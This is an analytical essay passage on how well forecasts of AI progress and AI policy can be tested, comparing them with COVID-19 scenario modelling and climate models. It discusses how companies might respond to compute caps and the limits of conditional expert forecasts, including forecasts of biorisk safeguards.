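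Epidemic modellers work with less stable relationships. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same scenarios, usually four at a time, that combined two uncertainties such as vaccine uptake and the spread of a new variant. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) examined nearly 1.8 million national and state projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*. They first checked which scenarios had stayed close to reality, then how accurate the projections for those scenarios were.

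The scenarios stayed close to actual events for 22 weeks on average, until an unanticipated variant invalidated an important assumption. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was consistently more reliable than any single team's, and its uncertainty ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should have. This is encouraging, but it covers only the scenarios that came close to happening. If vaccination went as the optimistic scenario assumed, nobody could test the deaths projected for low uptake or the estimate of how many lives vaccination had saved.

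Some AI forecasts can be tested in the same way. Anyone who learned OpenAI's actual R&D compute could put it into Whitfill and colleagues' equation and compare the predicted time horizon with METR's measurements. The early signs are unfavourable. Recent horizons have grown faster than the equation predicts from compute, and fewer large models are visible than Epoch AI's paths predict from spending. Compute and spending were easier to predict than their effects, which is the reverse of Hansen's error.

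The reason for a change matters in AI forecasts in a way that it doesn't in climate forecasts. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by a tonne has the same effect on warming whether a treaty or a recession causes the cut, so testing a climate model against past warming also supports its estimate of what cutting emissions would do. In AI, a company that can't buy chips would behave differently from one that has plenty but may use only 15 percent of them for capability research, so correctly predicting the first company's behavior wouldn't show that a model could predict the second's.

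There is also far less data for AI than the COVID-19 hub had, with its 50 states, weekly figures and many rounds of projections. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, which copy one another, and a takeoff would happen once. The 22 weeks are also a reason to doubt that a long AI scenario would stay valid. Reasoning models raised the growth of the capability index from 6 to 14 points a year, much as a new variant changes an epidemic, and *AI 2040* covers 14 years.

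Companies could test individual links more directly. The elasticity of research to compute, which affects the slowdown factor, comes from a poll of researchers. A company could instead measure it by giving randomly chosen teams less compute for a few months and comparing their progress with that of the other teams, though this wouldn't show what happens when every team loses compute at once.

### Responses that the models leave out

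Holding everything else fixed also leaves out how people would respond to the measure. The table shows the direction of the error in the estimated delay from ignoring each response, where delay means the extra time before anyone in the world reaches a given capability.

| Response left out | Error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Rivals outside the rule speed up | Too long |
| Rivals have fewer new models to copy | Too short |
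| Chips and researchers move to companies outside the rule | Too long |
| Companies prepare before the rule starts | Too long |
| Researchers find methods that need less compute | Too long |
| Algorithms improve more slowly because companies run fewer experiments | Too short |
| Companies use accumulated chips when the rule ends | Too long |

The strictest version of the AI Futures Project's compute rule, which sends all compute to customers, would still allow some of these responses. Companies could generate and store training data before the rule starts, and human engineers could keep reducing the compute needed to run models while it is in force. Each chip would then support more AI researchers when the pause ended, so the pause would delay frontier progress by less time than it lasted.

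Comparing progress before and after a rule would also overstate its effect if companies prepared for it. Suppose capability grows by 7 index points every six months and a cap halves this to 3.5. If companies know the start date and bring 2 points of progress forward, they gain 9 points in the six months before the cap and 1.5 in the six months after. Progress would appear to slow by a factor of 6 instead of 2.

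A study that stopped on the day the cap ended would overestimate the lasting delay, because it would miss the catching up that accumulated chips allow afterwards. The AI Futures Project considers this a smaller problem for an American rule than for a treaty that might last for decades. Under a treaty, an analyst who counted only the monitored chips would also overestimate the delay, because hidden projects could still advance.

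Most of the entries in the table make the delay look too long, but counting them doesn't give the total error. The effect on copying, which a simulation of American companies alone leaves out, could be one of the largest. Efficiency gains could outweigh it if limits on compute led the best researchers to concentrate on saving compute. The slowdown factor accounts for fewer experiments, but it assumes researchers would look for the same kinds of ideas as before.

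Gan's estimate of the fall in risk could be too large or too small, depending on how rivals respond. If rivals gained the revenue that a cautious company gave up, that company would have less influence over the frontier, and the estimate would be too large. If rivals used the published safety research, the estimate would be too small, because the model counts only the benefit to one company.

### Asking forecasters for both answers

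Forecasters can consider responses that no equation includes, so a government might ask them how likely an outcome is with and without a policy. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, shows that even defining the condition takes a lot of work. It describes a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by more than it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, so that a year's progress takes four months. It also defines effective compute, because people could otherwise answer different questions. A condition such as "if the United States paces AI" would need at least as much detail, including the size of the cap, its start date and how strictly the government enforces it.

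The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for probabilities with and without safeguards in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4 percent if mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on the models were also in place.

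Most of the experts expected AI to reach the virology level after 2030, but a model released in April 2025 had already reached it. This error doesn't show that they were wrong about the safeguards, but it gives some reason for caution, because they misjudged the technology that the safeguards were meant to control. The predicted fall from 1.5 to 0.4 percent can't realistically be checked, because even at the higher rate such an epidemic would occur about once in 67 years.

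Accurate conditional probabilities can also be misleading about a policy's effect. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove alarming or mild. Without a policy, the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if it is alarming and 4 percent if it is mild, and the policy halves both risks. Governments have a 60 percent chance of adopting it in the alarming case and a 10 percent chance in the mild one. A calibrated forecaster will estimate the risk at 17 percent if governments adopt the policy and 15 percent if they don't. The policy appears slightly harmful because governments adopt it mostly when the danger is high.

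The remedy is to specify what governments know when they decide. A forecaster could assume, for example, that Congress is evenly divided on a 15 percent cap in March 2027 and that one member's absence determines the result. The forecasts with and without the cap would then describe nearly the same world in other respects. Only one of the two could ever be scored, but forecasters could build a record on smaller measures, such as state laws and companies' own rules. In a set of 50 such questions, perhaps 25 of the conditions would come true. Forecasters could also predict changes within six months of a cap, such as in the share of compute going to customers and the growth of the capability index. A forecaster who expects a year's delay should predict different figures from one who expects none, even for dates long before 2029.
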